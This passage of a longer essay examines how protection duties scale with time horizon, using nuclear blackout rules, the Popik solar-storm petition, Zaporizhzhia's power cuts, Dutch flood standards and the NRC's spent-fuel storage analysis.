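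The rule, 10 CFR 50.63, *Loss of all alternating current power*, requires a plant to withstand a blackout "for a specified duration" and then recover. The duration depends on how many backup power sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose outside power and how long restoring that power would probably take. For most American plants, it was four or eight hours.

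On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the coast of Japan cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them, along with switchgear and batteries. Several reactors lost power together, and three melted down over the following days. The American rule was based on the assumption that a blackout would affect only one reactor on a site and that power would return within hours.

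In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for worse, and in 2019 its *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* turned the order into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155. Under the rule's text in the eCFR, a company must assume that the plant has lost all alternating current and its normal access to the river, sea or other place where it sends its waste heat. The company must have plans to get equipment and supplies from outside that keep the fuel cool "indefinitely", or until the site can manage without help.

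No tank lasts indefinitely, so the rule requires a way to keep refilling it. A plant that had to survive a four-hour power cut could rely on supplies already on site, but one that has to survive a cut of unlimited length also needs suppliers and passable roads. In this case, a longer duration did widen the range of things that could affect the protection, but the duration that grew was the length of a single power cut. The period over which the plant had to be protected was decades both before and after the change.

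### Planning for the length of a power cut

None of the factors in the 1988 rule is a cause of power loss. Distant events can harm the fuel only by changing something in its immediate surroundings, and most would do so by cutting the power. A buffer against power loss helps against every event that acts this way, so the company can plan for the length of a power cut without knowing what will cause it.

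Suppose a plant loses outside power λ times a year on average and its buffer lasts for a time B. If the generators work, the fuel is in danger only when the length of the power cut, D, exceeds B. The threat rate that remains is λ × P(D > B), where P(D > B) is the chance that any given power cut outlasts the buffer. For a small tolerance ε over a horizon T, the company needs

λ × P(D > B) ≤ ε/T.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, and the company accepts a 1% chance of failure over the plant's remaining life. If the plant has four years left to run, the company can allow one power cut in 20 to outlast the buffer. With 40 years left, it can allow only one in 200, and will probably need a larger tank. The horizon changes only how long a power cut the company must be ready for.

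To choose the tank, someone has to estimate the length of the one power cut in 200, and distant causes matter to that estimate. Crews can usually repair a local fault quickly, because they, their spare parts and the plant's diesel come from places that still have electricity. A power cut that lasts for months needs a cause that also affects those places or stops the crews from reaching the fault. This supports a narrower form of premise 2 (that rarer threats tend to start farther away), namely that very long power cuts tend to have causes that cover a wide area. The pattern doesn't hold for rare threats in general. At Fukushima, the earthquake began offshore, but the wave did its damage by flooding the buffer itself.

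### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Electrical failures can spread across a whole grid within seconds, so even a goal with a short horizon must guard against distant ones, unlike groundwater pollution, which takes months to reach a distant well. On 28 April 2025, just before 12:33, a substation transformer near Granada in southern Spain disconnected, and the grid lost the solar and wind power flowing through it. Other generators disconnected as the voltage rose. According to an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, the whole system of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than half a minute.

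The four of Spain's seven reactors that were running shut down automatically, and their emergency diesel generators started. Three of the four, at Ascó and Vandellós in Catalonia, are more than 500 kilometres from Granada. Spain's grid operator had restored the transmission network by about four the next morning, well before a week's supply of diesel would have run out.

A supervisor responsible for one of those reactors for a single eight-hour shift needed the diesel generators as much as someone responsible for it for 40 years, because a distant grid failure could still affect the reactor during that shift. But the supervisor didn't have to know anything about voltage control in Andalusia, because the generators respond to a loss of outside power whatever the cause.

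The same eight-hour horizon makes more difference for a pool of used fuel. If the water would last a week without power, a power cut that starts during the shift can't uncover the fuel before the shift ends. So whether a guard with a short horizon can ignore a distant threat depends on both how fast the threat travels and how quickly the target would fail without help. A supervisor responsible only for the present shift has no reason to order diesel that will arrive next week, and the supervisor of the next shift has no reason to either.

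### A petition about a solar storm

Three days after the Fukushima tsunami, Thomas Popik petitioned the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on behalf of the Foundation for Resilient Societies. The agency docketed the petition as PRM-50-96. The NRC's *Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by Thomas Popik* (2011) explains that the agency found so little information about the foundation that it decided to treat Popik as the petitioner.

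Popik was concerned about solar storms. Eruptions on the Sun's surface can throw charged particles at the Earth and disturb its magnetic field, which drives electric currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers that connect them. A draft of the Foundation for Resilient Societies' *Petition for Rulemaking* relies on a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to that report, a storm that comes about once in 100 years would probably bring down the grid in two large areas of the United States and ruin about 350 of these transformers. Replacing them would take one to two years, during which about two-thirds of American nuclear plants would be without grid power.

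According to an earlier NRC study cited in the draft, the fuel would be uncovered 4 to 22 days after cooling is lost, depending on the reactor design and the age of the fuel. The zirconium tubes around the fuel could then catch fire, in a building that wouldn't hold in radiation as a reactor's does. Popik therefore asked for emergency systems that could cool and refill the pools for two years without operators or fuel deliveries.

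The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, called the petition speculative. It pointed out that after the worst such storm in modern history, grid operators restored 83% of the power within 11 hours. It also argued that a country without outside help for two years would have suffered a cataclysmic loss of infrastructure, and that this scenario needed a national assessment before one agency alone wrote rules for it.

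In 2012 the NRC disagreed with much of this. The largest solar storm on record had struck 153 years earlier, in 1859, and traces in polar ice suggested that it was the biggest in 500 years. The agency therefore estimated that such a storm recurs once every 153 to 500 years. The chance of one occurring within 40 years is 33% at Popik's rate of once in 100 years, and between 8% and 23% at the NRC's rates. Nobody knew how likely such a storm was to cause a grid collapse lasting years.

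The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid had suggested that a long grid collapse was unlikely, but it used "severe" for a storm that comes once in 100 years. The NRC didn't find this reassurance compelling, because it considers events that occur once in 1,000 years or even less often when it licenses plants.

That threshold is a rate per year, so it would be the same for a plant due to close next spring. The NRC added the solar storm to its list because it tolerates so little risk in any year, and the length of the duty had little influence on that decision.

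The NRC worried more about the length of the power cut. If a blackout lasted beyond seven days, the company would turn first to its fuel suppliers, then to the local authorities, the state and its National Guard, and finally the federal government. The local authorities would generally have no transport equipment of their own. The NRC wrote that in a widespread blackout lasting up to several months, supplies might not reach the plants in time. It agreed to consider the petition's concerns in stages.

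Thirteen years later, the NRC's *Long-Term Cooling and Unattended Water Makeup of Spent Fuel Pools* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025, denied what remained of the petition and concluded that no safety concern required the changes. The 2019 rule had already dealt with part of the petition by requiring plans for outside help. By 2025 the agency thought that a solar storm might cause local grid failures but was unlikely to cause a widespread, long-term one. It cited better models, a new standard for the grid, and the ability of more than 80% of the largest transformers to resist the currents. Forecasters can also warn grid operators that a storm is coming.

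If a storm did bring down the grid, the NRC expected plants to have seven days' fuel and to obtain more through existing contracts or with government help. It also said that stand-alone diesel pumps can refill a pool without electricity. It answered the concern that operators might not reach the plant by saying that plants had stayed safe during the COVID-19 pandemic despite staff shortages. That is weak evidence about a grid collapse, since electricity and fuel deliveries continued during the pandemic.

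The decision doesn't estimate how often a storm might cause a grid collapse lasting months, an estimate the agency also lacked in 2012. But the engineering changes make the petition's scenario less likely than it looked in 2011.

When a large enough buffer seems excessive, a regulator may try to reduce the threat at its source instead. Nobody can prevent solar storms, so the closest option is to strengthen the grid. The NRC has no direct authority over transmission lines and depends on the energy regulator, the grid's standards body and the government's space weather forecasters to do this work. A change in any of those institutions could weaken the protection of a fuel pool. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC discontinues spent fuel pool rulemaking* mentions a press report that staff cuts had affected the forecasting center the same spring the NRC cited its warnings.

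### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, has shown what happens when power cuts outlast the backup generators' fuel on site. Russian forces seized the plant in March 2022. Its six reactors are shut down, but they and the fuel pools still need cooling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, keeps a team at the site. According to its *Update 343*, ten power lines connected the plant to the grid before the war, four of 750 kilovolts and six of 330. By November 2026 the plant depended on a single 330-kilovolt line.

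The IAEA's *Update 114* (2022) reports that shelling cut the plant's last working 750-kilovolt line in October 2022. Crews repaired it the next day. A few days later the plant lost power again, and Ukraine's nuclear company blamed shelling damage to a distant substation. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this showed how vulnerable the plant was with only one line. Most of the power cuts in the next three years were short. The seventh, in May 2023, lasted several hours, and one on 4 July 2025 lasted almost four.

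The table lists five of the power cuts, with the diesel stock reported around the time.

| Outside power lost | Length | Diesel on site |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2022 | one day | 10 days |
| 23 September 2025 | one month | about 20 days |
| 20 August 2026 | 18 days | more than 10 days |
| 8 November 2026 | several hours | about two weeks, for a limited number of generators |
| 25 November 2026 | still without power on 27 November | more than 10 days, with two generators running |

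Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost grid power on 23 September 2025, for the tenth time in the war, according to AFP's *Major outage ended at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2025). Shortly before, the plant had filled its tanks with enough diesel for about 20 days, NucNet's *IAEA confirms backup onsite power sufficient for 20 days* reports. The power cut lasted a month, and the plant got through it because diesel deliveries continued. About a week into the cut, the plant's managers told the IAEA that regular deliveries kept more than ten days' worth of diesel on site, according to the news site SpaceWar.

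In 2026 the diesel deliveries failed as well. Military activity had forced the plant to postpone a shipment planned for May, so its stock was already smaller than planned when fighting north of the Dnipro river cut its only working power line on 20 August. At the start of September, the plant's operators said shelling had closed the access roads, and Grossi warned of a station blackout within about ten days (World Nuclear News, *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators*). IAEA staff watched trucks bring several dozen tonnes of diesel from two nearby stores. By 7 September the plant was running only two generators to make the fuel last (Katola, 2026, *Russia burns occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's last-resort generators as everyday power*).

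Power returned that day. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* reports that the IAEA had arranged its seventh local ceasefire so that crews could clear mines and Ukrainian technicians could spend three days on repairs. A similar truce had ended the month-long power cut of 2025. Both armies set up ceasefire zones around the damaged lines, which AP (2025) called a rare case of cooperation between them.

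The Zaporizhzhia plant lost external power for the 27th time on 8 November 2026 and got it back within hours. It lost power for the 28th time at 05:28 on 25 November. Four of the 19 diesel generators started, and the staff switched two of them off to save fuel. They also turned off the heating, although it was freezing outside (Report, *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power*, 2026). Two days later the plant was still on diesel, and the IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth ceasefire (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026).

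These figures are evidence against a constant threat rate. The first ten power cuts took about 43 months and the next 18 took 14, so the yearly rate rose more than fivefold. An estimate made in the summer of 2025 from three years of careful records would have been far too low for the months that followed. At least two of the 28 power cuts, or about one every two and a half years, lasted longer than ten days, so a ten-day tank would have run dry each time without fresh deliveries.

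If the generators had run dry, the reactor fuel would not have melted immediately, because the reactors have been shut down for years and their fuel gives off far less heat than it once did. But UN News (2025), citing the IAEA, reports that the fuel could still melt in a complete blackout if nobody restored power in time, so the plant also has mobile generators.

Premise 3 holds that the guard can't neutralise some threats at the target. For the first ten days or so of each power cut at Zaporizhzhia, this was false. The operators didn't need to know who had fired at which substation, or why. After that, whether the premise held depended on whether trucks could use the road and, when they couldn't, on whether two armies would stop shooting near one power line for three days. The IAEA acted at the source only in a limited sense. It dealt with the part of the war that kept the repair crew from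 reaching the line, without ending the war or even the fighting in the region.

### Why not store more fuel?

A plant can prepare for a power cut of any known length by storing enough diesel to outlast it. If 20 days of fuel is too little, the operators could store 60. That would have carried Zaporizhzhia through both of its long power cuts of 2025 and 2026 without deliveries.

Whatever cuts the power may also reach the stored fuel or the generators that burn it. Fukushima's generators had fuel, but they were in the path of the tsunami. In a war, a tank three times the size is also a larger target. The IAEA's *Update 283* (2025) notes that Zaporizhzhia's main diesel store is outside the plant's perimeter. An IAEA team visited the store after an unconfirmed report of a large leak and found no damage.

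The stock can also shrink before anyone needs it. When Zaporizhzhia lost power in March 2023, it had enough diesel to run eight generators for 15 days, according to the IAEA's *Director General Statement to the Board of Governors* (2023). In November 2026 it had enough to run two for a little over ten days. If each generator burns about the same amount, the earlier stock was up to six times as large but would have lasted only about five days longer. The plant had made its remaining fuel last by switching equipment off, and it could switch off little more.

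Running backup generators for longer also takes more than extra fuel. Popik's two years is 104 times as long as the seven days that American plants' fuel supplies are meant to last, although cooling only the pools would take much less power than running all of a plant's emergency equipment. Diesel degrades in storage, and standby engines need oil, spare parts and mechanics to run for two years. Popik wanted systems that could run unattended because he doubted that the staff would have food. The head of Rosatom, the Russian state company in charge at Zaporizhzhia, told reporters in September 2026 that the plant couldn't rely on its diesel generators indefinitely, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

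But the need for cooling also shrinks over time. According to an NRC report quoted in the Foundation for Resilient Societies' draft, air alone can keep used fuel from melting after roughly three years in a pool. Companies can therefore move old fuel into dry casks that need no pumps. A permanently closed plant needs its buffer for only a few years, and a finite stock could in principle cover that whole period. A working plant can't wait for its fuel to cool, because each refuelling typically adds another third of a reactor core to the pool.

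## Dutch flood defences: a permanent duty with a yearly standard

The duty to keep the Netherlands dry has no end date, unlike a nuclear plant's cooling duty, which ends some years after the plant closes, once its fuel is cool enough. About a quarter of the country lies below sea level, and the sea and other large waters could flood a little more than half of it, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026), a letter from the Dutch infrastructure minister to parliament. In an earlier letter, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023), the minister at the time wrote that the work is never finished and that about nine million people live in the area at risk, which produces about 70% of the country's economic output.

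Twenty-one regional water boards and Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency for waterways and roads, look after about 3,500 kilometres of dikes, dunes, dams and storm surge barriers. The law divides these defences into 237 stretches.

### A probability for each stretch

The Dutch have set flood standards as probabilities since the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* traces the old standards to work by David van Dantzig and J. Kriens for the committee that advised the government after the flood. Those standards ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 a year around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague.

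A new system took effect in 2017. The decree that now contains it, Omgevingsweb's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*, limits the yearly probability that each stretch of flood defence will fail and let the land behind it flood badly enough to cause deaths or substantial economic damage. Some defences, such as the Afsluitdijk, the dam across the mouth of the IJsselmeer, protect other dikes from the full force of the water. For these, the standard limits the yearly probability of a failure that puts much more load on the dikes behind them.

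The ministry's basic rule is that nobody's chance of dying in a flood may exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, allowing for the chance of evacuation. It sets a stricter standard where a flood could kill many people, do great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure. STOWA, the water boards' research foundation, lists six classes of standard, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year, but Dutch Water Sector, a trade publication, gives the strictest as 1 in 1,000,000.

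Each stretch also has a signalling value, which is stricter than the legal limit. Under the amending act in Staatsblad (2016), the manager must tell the minister when the flood probability exceeds this value. That leaves time to plan repairs before the probability exceeds the legal limit.

### Yearly and whole-horizon tolerance

A stretch of flood defence that exactly meets a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year has about a 1% chance of flooding over 100 years, 9.5% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000. If parliament had instead limited the chance of flooding to 1% over the whole of this permanent duty, no fixed yearly chance above zero would be low enough.

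A yearly tolerance keeps the cut-off rate constant, so a water board doesn't have to prepare for rarer storms in its second century than in its first.

The drawback of a yearly standard is that it allows for a flood sooner or later. The ministry says nobody can rule one out, and its policy also covers evacuation, building in ways that limit the damage, and rebuilding afterwards. A yearly standard suits something that people can restore. After the 1953 flood, the Dutch closed the breaches, pumped the land dry and went on protecting it. The standard would suit a unique painting less well, because a painting destroyed by fire in year 900 would be lost for all later years.

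A yearly standard also gives every generation the same protection. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, somebody who lives for 80 years has a 0.08% chance of dying in a flood, whether they are born in 2020 or 2520. A limit of 1% over 1,000 years doesn't guarantee this, because almost all of the risk could fall in a single century.

The standards apply to each stretch, not to the whole country. There are 215 stretches, excluding the 22 defences that protect other defences. If each stretch failed once in 3,000 years on average, the country would have one failure about every 14 years. The real standards vary, and one storm could break several stretches at once, which would make floods less frequent but larger.

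### Reviewing a duty that doesn't end

The managers must assess every stretch at least once every 12 years. Until 2023 they did so every six years, according to *Bouwwerk hoogwaterbescherming*, a guide from ENW, the Dutch network of flood protection experts. The first round under the new standards ended in 2022. In its 2023 letter, the ministry reported that 28% of the stretches met their signalling value and another 10% met only the legal limit. A further 36% failed the limit, and the remaining 26% failed it by a wide margin.

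These results look worse than they are. Each stretch gets a single verdict based on its weakest points, and usually only part of it needs work. Some of the calculated flood probabilities were higher than the managers expected from experience, partly because the models used cautious assumptions. The ministry had also expected many stretches to fall short, because it based the standards on the population and economy it foresaw for 2050 and gave the managers until 1 January of that year to meet them. Two more assessment rounds will end before then, in 2034 and 2046.

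The target still looks hard to reach. By January 2026, after ten years of the joint programme, the managers had brought 230 of the 1,400 kilometres that need strengthening up to standard. That is 23 kilometres a year, and they now need to average about 49 to meet the target. The 2026 edition of Deltaprogramma, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, estimates that 80% of people had the basic level of protection in 2020 and that 83% will have it in 2030.

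In 2023 the ministry estimated that the work up to 2050 would cost roughly €24 billion, with a wide margin of error, but the state and the water boards had agreed to contribute about €12.6 billion. Protection that depends on public money for decades must guard against budget decisions as well as rare weather.

The government also reviews the standards themselves every 12 years, and a review can loosen them. After the latest review, the minister planned to relax the standard for one stretch on the island of Terschelling from 1 in 3,000 a year to 1 in 100. Over 30 years, this would raise the permitted chance of a flood there from 1% to 26%. The ministry argues that residents would still have the basic level of protection, because it had underestimated how easily people on the islands could get to safety. Officials in the north wanted a separate standard for the islands, but the minister refused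 because he wanted the same method everywhere.

### What still changes with time

Dikes must be improved over time to keep meeting the same standard, because the rising sea and sinking land both raise the water relative to the top of the dike. Dutch engineers measure this effect with the decimation height, which Rijkswaterstaat's *Toepasbaarheidstoets CR2011* explains is the rise in water level that makes a flood about ten times as likely. At Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, it is roughly 75 centimetres.

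Suppose a dike now just meets a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the sea there rises by 5 millimetres a year, and nobody raises the dike. After 150 years its flood probability will be 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of at least one flood during those 150 years is 5.7%, compared with 1.5% if the sea level had stayed the same.

Dutch flood planners have to look ahead, and how far depends mainly on how long their countermeasures take. Sand on a beach is quick to replace, and Rijkswaterstaat adds about 12 million cubic metres to the coast each year. Ruimtelijke Adaptatie, a Dutch information service on climate adaptation, attributes four million of that to keeping pace with sea level rise. Storm surge barriers, which take far longer to replace, reach the end of their lives in the second half of this century, and the Deltaprogramma (2026) edition for 2027 already calls for preparing the choices about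 what to do then. Planners of dike works use a rolling 12-year horizon, so the plan for 2025 to 2036 replaces the one for 2024 to 2035.

The then minister, Mark Harbers, told parliament that the government had also commissioned studies of how a sea-level rise of up to five metres would affect the defences. The Dutch need these studies because their duty to maintain the defences will still apply when the sea has risen. If the duty lasted only one year, the studies would be of no use, even with the same yearly standard.

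In September 2026 Co Verdaas, the commissioner in charge of the Delta Programme, presented its six-yearly review, which concluded that continuing on the current course was not an option (Deltaprogramma, 2026). Verdaas wanted the country to double its yearly spending on water from about €11 billion, and warned that "we are not going to make it with technology alone" (IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*). Much of his concern was about drought, salt water and heavy rain, which higher dikes do not prevent.

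### Water from Germany and Switzerland

The Rhine flows from the Swiss Alps through Germany to the Netherlands. Its water level at the Dutch border depends partly on decisions made upstream. Germany can reduce the amount of water that arrives at once by letting the river spread over fields during a flood, but raising German dikes may increase it.

A dike breach in Germany can also threaten the Netherlands, because some Rhine dike systems cross the border and the water can flow into the land behind Dutch dikes. During the first assessment round, the managers also looked at defences abroad. They found no great risk to the Netherlands except along the Rhine, where the possible consequences of a German breach were relatively large.

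So far, the Netherlands has responded mostly by studying these sources. Deltares, a Dutch research institute, is working with foreign institutes to find out how upstream measures affect the Netherlands. They have built a database of existing and planned projects in the Rhine basin and are estimating the maximum amount of floodwater the basin could hold back. The ministry expects results in 2027 and will use them in talks with the neighbouring countries. In December 2025 the Netherlands renewed its flood agreement with the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia until 2030, focusing on information exchange and joint research.

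On 4 December 2026 the Dutch government named areas along the rivers, eight of them new, where it wants to keep land free to make more room for the water, according to Rijksoverheid's *Ruimte voor de rivier om overstromingen te voorkomen* (2026). The government hopes to fix the boundaries in 2029, and works such as moving a dike or digging a side channel won't be necessary until after 2050. People can go on living and farming in these areas, but anyone planning a new housing estate there has to take into account that the land is reserved.

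This is defence near the target, with Dutch land as the buffer. Talks about storing water in Germany could lead to action at the source, but the research has to come first. Even a guard with a one-year duty would have to watch the Rhine, because a flood wave takes only days to travel down it. The permanent duty adds a reason to care about what Germany will build over the coming decades.

### Why a little more height goes a long way

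The decimation height also works in the guard's favour. If high water levels thin out exponentially, each extra 75 centimetres of dike at Hook of Holland makes it ten times less likely that the sea comes over the top. Let d be the decimation height, and let h₀ be the dike height that meets a given whole-horizon tolerance for T₀ years. For a horizon of T years, the height needed is

h = h₀ + d × log₁₀(T/T₀).

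If a 5-metre dike has a 1% chance of overflowing in a century, a dike with the same chance over 1,000 years needs to be 5.75 metres high, and one for a million years needs to be 8 metres. So even a guard with a fixed limit on the total risk over the whole period could protect for much longer by building a slightly higher dike, as long as the sea level didn't change.

If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the dike would need to be raised by 5 metres over 1,000 years to stay at the same standard, whereas making it ten times safer takes a single addition of 75 centimetres. Over long periods, most of the extra height goes towards keeping up with the rising sea.

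Height also protects only against water coming over the top. Many dikes along the Meuse fail their standard because water could seep underneath and carry sand away, which can undermine them. Storm surge barriers protect only if they close. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam may fail to do so once in 100 closures, and its ageing software needs replacing, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. In 2025, two of the country's six barriers missed their legal requirements. In October 1944, British bombers broke the sea dike of Walcheren to flood the island's German defenders, which an extra metre of height would not have prevented.

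### Noise, barriers and heavy tails

The same logarithm appears in many systems that small random disturbances keep shaking. Imagine the ball from Flint's valley under a constant rain of tiny pushes. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long such a particle takes on average to get over the rim, and the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell later proved a general version. When the noise is weak, the mean escape time τ is roughly

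τ ≈ A × e^(b/s),

where b is the height of the barrier, s is the strength of the noise, and A is a time that depends on the shape of the valley. If the barrier rises from 10 to 20 times the strength of the noise, the ball stays in the valley about 22,000 times as long. Put the other way round, the barrier needs to grow only with the logarithm of the time it has to last.

This works because the ball can escape only if many small pushes happen to add up in the same direction. It stops working if the pushes are sometimes enormous. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an event falls much more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. For example, an event twice as large might be only four times as rare. One huge push can then throw the ball out of the valley, and the mean escape time grows only as a power of the distance to the edge.

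The table compares two threats that both require a defence of 5 units to keep the chance of failure over 100 years to 1%. The first becomes ten times as rare with each 0.75-unit increase in size, known as its decimation height. The second becomes four times as rare each time its size doubles.

| Horizon | Yearly probability allowed | Defence needed, exponential threat | Defence needed, heavy-tailed threat |
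|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 5.75 | 16 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 6.5 | 50 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100 million | 8 | 500 |

It can be hard to tell which kind of threat a guard faces. Rijkswaterstaat's *Waterstanden Nederlandse kust en estuaria* fits two families of curves to high water levels on the Dutch coast, the generalized Pareto and the Weibull. A Pareto curve can have an exponential or a heavy tail, depending on a parameter that engineers have to estimate from the data. Tide gauge records are far shorter than 10,000 years, so the most important part of the curve is an extrapolation.

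Premise 3, that the guard can't neutralise rare threats at the target, is therefore wrong when the probability of a threat falls exponentially with its size and doesn't change over time. In that case, the guard can meet a much longer horizon with a modest addition to the local defence. The premise is more plausible when the threat is heavy-tailed, keeps growing, or bypasses the defence. For a reactor, whether the premise holds depends on how the lengths of power cuts are distributed. If a cut ten times as long is only ten times as rare, a horizon ten times as long needs a fuel tank ten times as large. The 28 power cuts at Zaporizhzhia are too few, and the site is too unusual, to show which pattern other plants should expect.

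## Storing spent nuclear fuel above ground for 60 years, 160 years or indefinitely

American nuclear companies have to guard their spent fuel until it can go to a permanent repository, which the United States doesn't have. Unlike the duty to protect the Netherlands from flooding, this one is supposed to end, but nobody knows when.

After four to six years in a reactor, fuel rods no longer produce energy efficiently. They still emit enough radiation to kill someone nearby within minutes, as Judge David Sentelle explained in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). After at least five years in a cooling pool, they can go into a dry cask, a steel container inside a larger shell of steel and concrete. The cask stands on a concrete pad, and air carries away the heat. The protection goal is to keep the fuel sealed, shielded and safe from theft.

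Nearly all spent fuel remains radioactive for thousands of years, according to the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). Congress passed a law in 1982 to have a repository built. In 2008 the Department of Energy applied for permission to build one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but withdrew the application in 2010 after a new president changed the policy. Most of the fuel has therefore stayed at the reactors that used it, and companies have enlarged their storage pools and packed the fuel more tightly.

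### An opening date that kept moving

In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, told the NRC to consider whether the spent fuel at two plants could be stored elsewhere by the time their licences expired in 2007 and 2009 and, if not, whether it could safely stay at the plants.

NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) describes how the agency's predictions about storage and disposal changed. In 1984 the NRC was reasonably sure that a repository would open by 2007–2009, and that fuel could stay safely at a plant for at least 30 years after its licence expired. In 1990 it moved the expected opening to the first quarter of the 21st century, so the longest expected wait grew from 25 years in 1984 to 35 years in 1990. In 2010 it dropped the date, predicting a repository "when necessary", and extended the storage period from at least 30 years to at least 60.

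Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision, and the court threw it out in 2012. Federal law requires agencies making major decisions to examine both how likely an environmental harm is and how bad it would be. An agency may skip examining how bad the harm would be only if it is so improbable as to be "remote and speculative". This is a legal version of the cut-off rate, but without a number. Sentelle held that being reasonably sure of getting a repository fell far short of showing that failure was a remote possibility. He wrote that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

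The court also found fault with the NRC's study of leaks and fires in the pools. The agency had relied on past leaks having done little harm to health, but the court wanted a study of future leaks because the fuel was going to stay for another 60 years. For fires, the agency had considered how unlikely they were but not what they would do. The NRC stopped issuing final licences that depended on the 2010 decision until it had dealt with these problems.

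### Three timeframes

The NRC's 2014 *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (NUREG-2157) considers storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for another 100 years after that, and indefinitely. The agency thought the 60-year case was the most likely. It didn't expect the indefinite case to happen, but a court had told it to consider what would follow if no repository ever opened.

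The table compares the three cases for fuel that stays at a reactor site.

| | 60 years | 160 years | Indefinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repository opens | by the end of the period | by the end of the period | never |
| Age some fuel could reach | 100 to 140 years | 200 to 240 years | no limit |
| Where the fuel is | pools and casks, with all of it in casks by the end | casks | casks |
| Replacement of casks and storage facilities | none, only routine maintenance | once | every 100 years |
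| Impact of accidents | small | small | small |
| Impact of sabotage or terrorism | small | small | small |
| Impact on historic and cultural sites | small | small to large | small to large |
| Impact of non-radioactive waste | small | small | small to moderate |

The NRC assumed that each site would have a building where workers could move fuel from old casks to new ones. In the indefinite case, the company replaces this building every century, along with the casks and the rest of the storage site. The NRC called the 100-year interval cautious, because casks degrade slowly, but it was still studying how they age over periods of up to 300 years.

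If workers move the fuel into new casks every 100 years, each cask needs to last only that long, however long the storage continues. But each repacking adds a risk of an accident. If each round at a site had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one over 10,000 years, or a hundred rounds, would be about 1%.

The NRC rates the damage to archaeological sites and the amount of ordinary rubble as greater for indefinite storage than for 60 years of storage, because the company keeps digging and rebuilding. It rates the risks from accidents and attacks as small however long storage lasts. These ratings combine an event's probability with its consequences, so the risk of a very bad accident can still be rated small if the accident is improbable enough.

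For indefinite storage, these ratings make sense only as judgements about the risk in any one period, like the yearly Dutch flood standard, not about the total risk.

One of the worst possible accidents, a fuel fire in a drained pool, can't happen once all the fuel is in casks. The NRC assumes this will be done within 60 years, so extending storage from 60 years to 160 doesn't add to the danger of a pool fire. The NRC based its estimates of pool fires mainly on two sites, one in Virginia and the other near Lake Michigan, and its earthquake data covered about 70% of reactor sites. Several states complained in court that these were not worst cases, and the NRC admitted they were not.

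The agency expected the environment around the sites to change gradually and predictably over all three periods. If it does, a company that rebuilds its storage pad every century can adapt by building the next one on higher ground. The "small" rating for climate change measures only the effect of storage on the climate, so it doesn't show whether that adaptation will be enough to protect the casks.

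Theft may become easier with time. *Commissioner Svinicki's Comments on SECY-14-0072* (2014) summarises the NRC's view that theft of spent fuel isn't credible. Making even a crude bomb from it would be less likely still, as that would require major chemical and metallurgical work. But radiation is part of what deters thieves. After the first few decades, most of the penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, whose radioactivity halves every 30 years. After 60 years a quarter of it is left, and after 160 years about 2.5%. As the radiation weakens, preventing theft depends more on fences and guards.

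### Assuming that the guard survives

All three cases are based on the assumption that institutional controls will continue. These are the measures people and organisations take to keep the fuel safe, such as licensing, guarding and paying for the sites and repairing the casks. The NRC acknowledged that losing these controls would be "catastrophic", but thought it a remote possibility.

The NRC gave most of its reasons for assuming continued control in Appendix B of the impact statement. The storage sites are highly visible, and the NRC thought a government was unlikely to abandon them, so it considered continued control the most reasonably foreseeable assumption. In the main text, the agency gave another reason, that the assumption allowed it to "reliably forecast" environmental impacts. Svinicki approved the rule but asked the staff to add the stronger argument from the appendix to the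 main text. She was right that the forecasting argument needed support, because making impacts easier to forecast is not evidence that the assumption is true.

Allison Macfarlane, a geologist who then chaired the NRC, approved the rule only in part. She argued that the agency should also study indefinite storage without institutional controls. In her comments on the vote, which Adams (2014) quotes in *Surface storage of used nuclear fuel*, she said the "elephant in the room" was whether the country needs a deep repository if storing waste on the surface for ever has such small impacts.

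A repository is meant to keep spent fuel away from people even after everyone has stopped looking after it, and a cask on a concrete pad can't do that for thousands of years. But if we assume that someone will always be there to replace the cask, burial loses its main advantage.

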